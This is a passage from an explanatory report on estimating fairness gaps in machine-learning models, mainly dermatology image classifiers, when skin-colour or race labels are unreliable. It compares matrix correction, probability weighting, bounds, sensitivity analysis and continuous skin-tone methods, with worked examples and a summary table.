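|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (decision tree model), 69% | 44% | 61% | 22% | 40% |
| Faces, 82% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 5% |
| Faces, 58% | 78% | 78% | 9% | 20% |

Weighting never helped here. A single matrix greatly improved the estimate with poor labels but made it worse with the best ones. Zhu and colleagues had no trusted labels, so they estimated the matrices from agreement between three sets of guesses, which requires the same assumption as the Dawid–Skene model. They attribute the weaker results of separate matrices on the defendant data to failures of that assumption. They suggest correcting when at least 15% of labels are wrong or the true gap is likely to be 10 points or more.

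Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine weighting with a second estimate. They plot whether the model was right against each person's probability of belonging to the group, and take the slope of the best-fitting straight line as the gap. In the first skin example the slope is 15 points, which matches the matrix correction. The true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the slope if two relationships run in the same direction. For example, this holds if the model is less accurate for true members of the group than for non-members with the same probability, and if, within each true group, it is less accurate for people with higher probabilities than for people with lower ones.

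A small sample with trusted labels can show whether both relationships hold. They don't in the glare example, where dark-skinned patients labelled dark fare better than those labelled light. Weighting gives an 8-point advantage for dark skin and the slope gives a 12-point advantage, so the true value, a 4-point disadvantage, lies outside the range between them.

LinkedIn uses weighting on a large scale. Osoba and colleagues estimate each member's probability of belonging to six racial groups, mostly from surname and postal area. The calculation runs on encrypted data so that no team sees a member's race probabilities and results together. The system also changes about 5% of self-reported race answers at random to protect the people who gave them. It repeats each calculation on 1,000 resampled datasets, and the team reports a disparity only if the groups' intervals don't all overlap. Neither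 of the two ranking systems in the paper showed a disparity by this test. This is weak evidence that no disparity exists, because weighting can shrink the measured gap and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant.

When raters' votes on medical images are used as weights, the share of votes for a group also has to match the probability that the image belongs to it. If all five raters choose type V, the image gets a weight of 1 for that type, but the raters may share an error. A team with some trusted labels can check how often images with each vote split belong to the group, and use that proportion as the weight instead. This correction is unnecessary if the audit is about skin colour as people like the raters perceive it.

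### Bounds

A team that doesn't know how label errors relate to the model's mistakes can still calculate the range of fairness gaps consistent with its data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the true gap usually can't be determined from imperfect group information alone, however much data there is. They also give formulas for the narrowest range that is certain to contain it.

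The calculation only requires counting. In the first skin example, 2,500 patients are labelled "dark", of whom 1,600 have dark skin. The model diagnoses 1,885 of the 2,500 correctly. At most 900 of those correct diagnoses can belong to light-skinned patients, so at least 985 belong to dark-skinned patients, and as many as 1,600 could. The model could also be right on none, some or all of the 400 dark-skinned patients labelled "light". Its accuracy on all 2,000 dark-skinned patients is therefore between 49% and 100%, and the accuracy gap is between 38 points against them and 18 points in their favour.

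A range that wide doesn't show which group the model serves better. It narrows quickly as labels become more accurate. If raters recognised 98% of dark-skinned patients and 99.5% of light-skinned ones, the range would be 10 to 17 points. Kallus and colleagues found a very wide range for mortgage approvals, because location or income predicted race poorly. Their range was narrow for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, because they had genetic data that predicted race well.

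*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested a related approach in 25,000 simulated audits. It listed thousands of complete datasets that would fit the incomplete data and calculated the gap in each. The range of these gaps always contained the true gap. Their average was correct on average across audits, but single estimates varied around the true gap by about 15 points, so the average cannot replace the range. The simulations covered only three yes-or-no variables, and the number of possible datasets grows exponentially as variables are added.

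### Sensitivity analysis

The extremes of such a range require implausible patterns, such as a model that is right on every dark-skinned patient whom raters labelled light. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a pattern would have to be to overturn the finding. In the first skin example, if the model's accuracy on wrongly labelled patients is within 10 points of its accuracy on correctly labelled patients of the same true skin colour, the true gap is between 6 and 24 points. For the gap to vanish, the model would have to be 17 points less accurate on light-skinned patients labelled dark than on those labelled light, and 17 points more accurate on dark-skinned patients labelled light than on those labelled dark. A team could use even a small validation sample to judge whether differences that large are likely.

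A passing result needs the same test. Suppose a hospital accepts gaps of up to 5 points and measures 3. Suppose also that label errors are independent of the model's errors and that 98% of the patients labelled light have light skin. The true gap then exceeds 5 points if fewer than 62% of the patients labelled dark have dark skin. Estimated labels can easily be that inaccurate, so this pass would be weak evidence of fairness unless the labels had been checked.

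Health researchers already run such analyses on other variables. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a study of medical records, calculates how many people in the comparison group would need to have had unrecorded stress for the results to fit various true effects. Another approach, probabilistic bias analysis, draws error rates at random from a plausible range, corrects the result with each draw and reports the spread of corrected results. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports one such analysis that assumes independent errors and two that allow dependent ones. Fairness auditors could also test both assumptions, since the independence assumption often matters more than the exact error rates.

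### Continuous skin tone

If each image has a measured skin colour, a team can estimate accuracy as a smooth function of the individual typology angle (ITA) instead of dividing patients into groups. A reading that is 1° higher or lower then no longer moves a patient into a different group, and averaging over a broad category doesn't hide a sharp fall in accuracy for the darkest skin.

Random measurement error still flattens the curve of accuracy against ITA. Suppose accuracy falls linearly from 85% at an ITA of 50° to 70% at −50°, and random error accounts for a quarter of the variation in measured ITA. The fitted line would fall by about 11 points over that range instead of 15. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability of the readings (0.75) corrects this, provided the error is random and the true relationship is linear. A constant error shifts the curve without changing its slope. If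 a device reads 36° too dark, a model that starts to fail on tan skin would appear to start failing only on much darker skin.

In the New York study, ITA computed from dermoscopic pixels agreed too poorly with colorimeter readings for a correction to be useful. A smooth curve fitted mostly to light skin can also hide how few dark-skinned patients there are, because it extends to −50° even if nobody in the dataset has skin that dark. The graph should therefore show the margin of error at the dark end and the number of patients there.

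Some published work on continuous skin tone studies how rare a tone is in the training images rather than how light or dark it is. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* used twelve statistical distances to measure how far each image's ITA values were from the typical pattern in the training images, then checked whether accuracy was lower where training images were scarce. An unusually pale image and an unusually dark one can be equally far from typical.

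### Training with unreliable groups

Some methods use unreliable labels to train a fairer model rather than to measure the fairness of an existing one. Celis and colleagues apply the inverted matrix during training, so that the fairness requirement applies to the estimated true groups. Wang and colleagues propose two methods that don't require the errors to be independent. One makes the model satisfy the requirement for every population within a set distance of the labelled group, which can be overcautious. The other extends the bounds of Kallus and colleagues and makes the model satisfy the requirement for every assignment of people to groups that fits the known error rates.

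Wrong labels seem to do more harm in training than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a training method that, on a set of face photographs, reduced the gap in positive predictions from 52.8 to 28.0 even with 30% of the group labels missing. The gap was 28.3 with 10% of the labels wrong, but 53.1 with 30% wrong, no better than with ordinary training. Leaving doubtful labels out of training may therefore be sensible, although the experiment removed labels at random and real disputed labels aren't random.

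Models trained in these ways still need to be tested with reliable labels, and some of the results in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) come from tests without them.

### Use on medical images

Apart from work on continuous skin tone, almost nobody seems to have used these methods on medical images. No published imaging audit appears to have used a matrix, weights or bounds to correct an accuracy gap for errors in skin colour or race labels. The nearest example is *Detection of crown-like structures in breast adipose tissue and clinical outcomes*, which compares African American and White women with breast cancer. Pathologists looked for signs of inflammation on one tissue section per patient and would have missed some cases. Assuming that the pathologists found 60% of cases and gave few false alarms, the researchers corrected the odds ratio between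 the two groups from 1.16 to 1.23, a small change compared with the uncorrected ratio's 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.84. They corrected for errors in reading the images but treated the race labels as correct.

The lack of trusted labels probably explains much of this, since most public image datasets offer no way to estimate an error matrix. The Memorial Sloan Kettering release is a possible starting point, though it includes few dark-skinned patients.

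The last table compares the methods on the two hypothetical tests, ignoring chance. Positive numbers mean lower accuracy on dark skin.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Independent errors (true gap 15) | Glare (true gap 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Labels only | Labels are right | 9.3 | −10 |
| Matrix correction | Label error matrix | Label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes within each true group | 15 | −12 |
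| Validation sample | Trusted labels for some patients the model got right and some it got wrong | Rechecked patients are representative | 15 | 4 |
| Weighting by probability | Probability of each group for every patient | The true group is unrelated to the model's mistakes among patients with the same evidence | 6.9 | −8 |
| Bounds | Label error matrix | Nothing about how errors are related | −18 to 38 | −20 to 20 |
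| Continuous skin tone | Measured colour for every patient | Colour readings are accurate, or their error is random and of known size | Not applicable | Not applicable |
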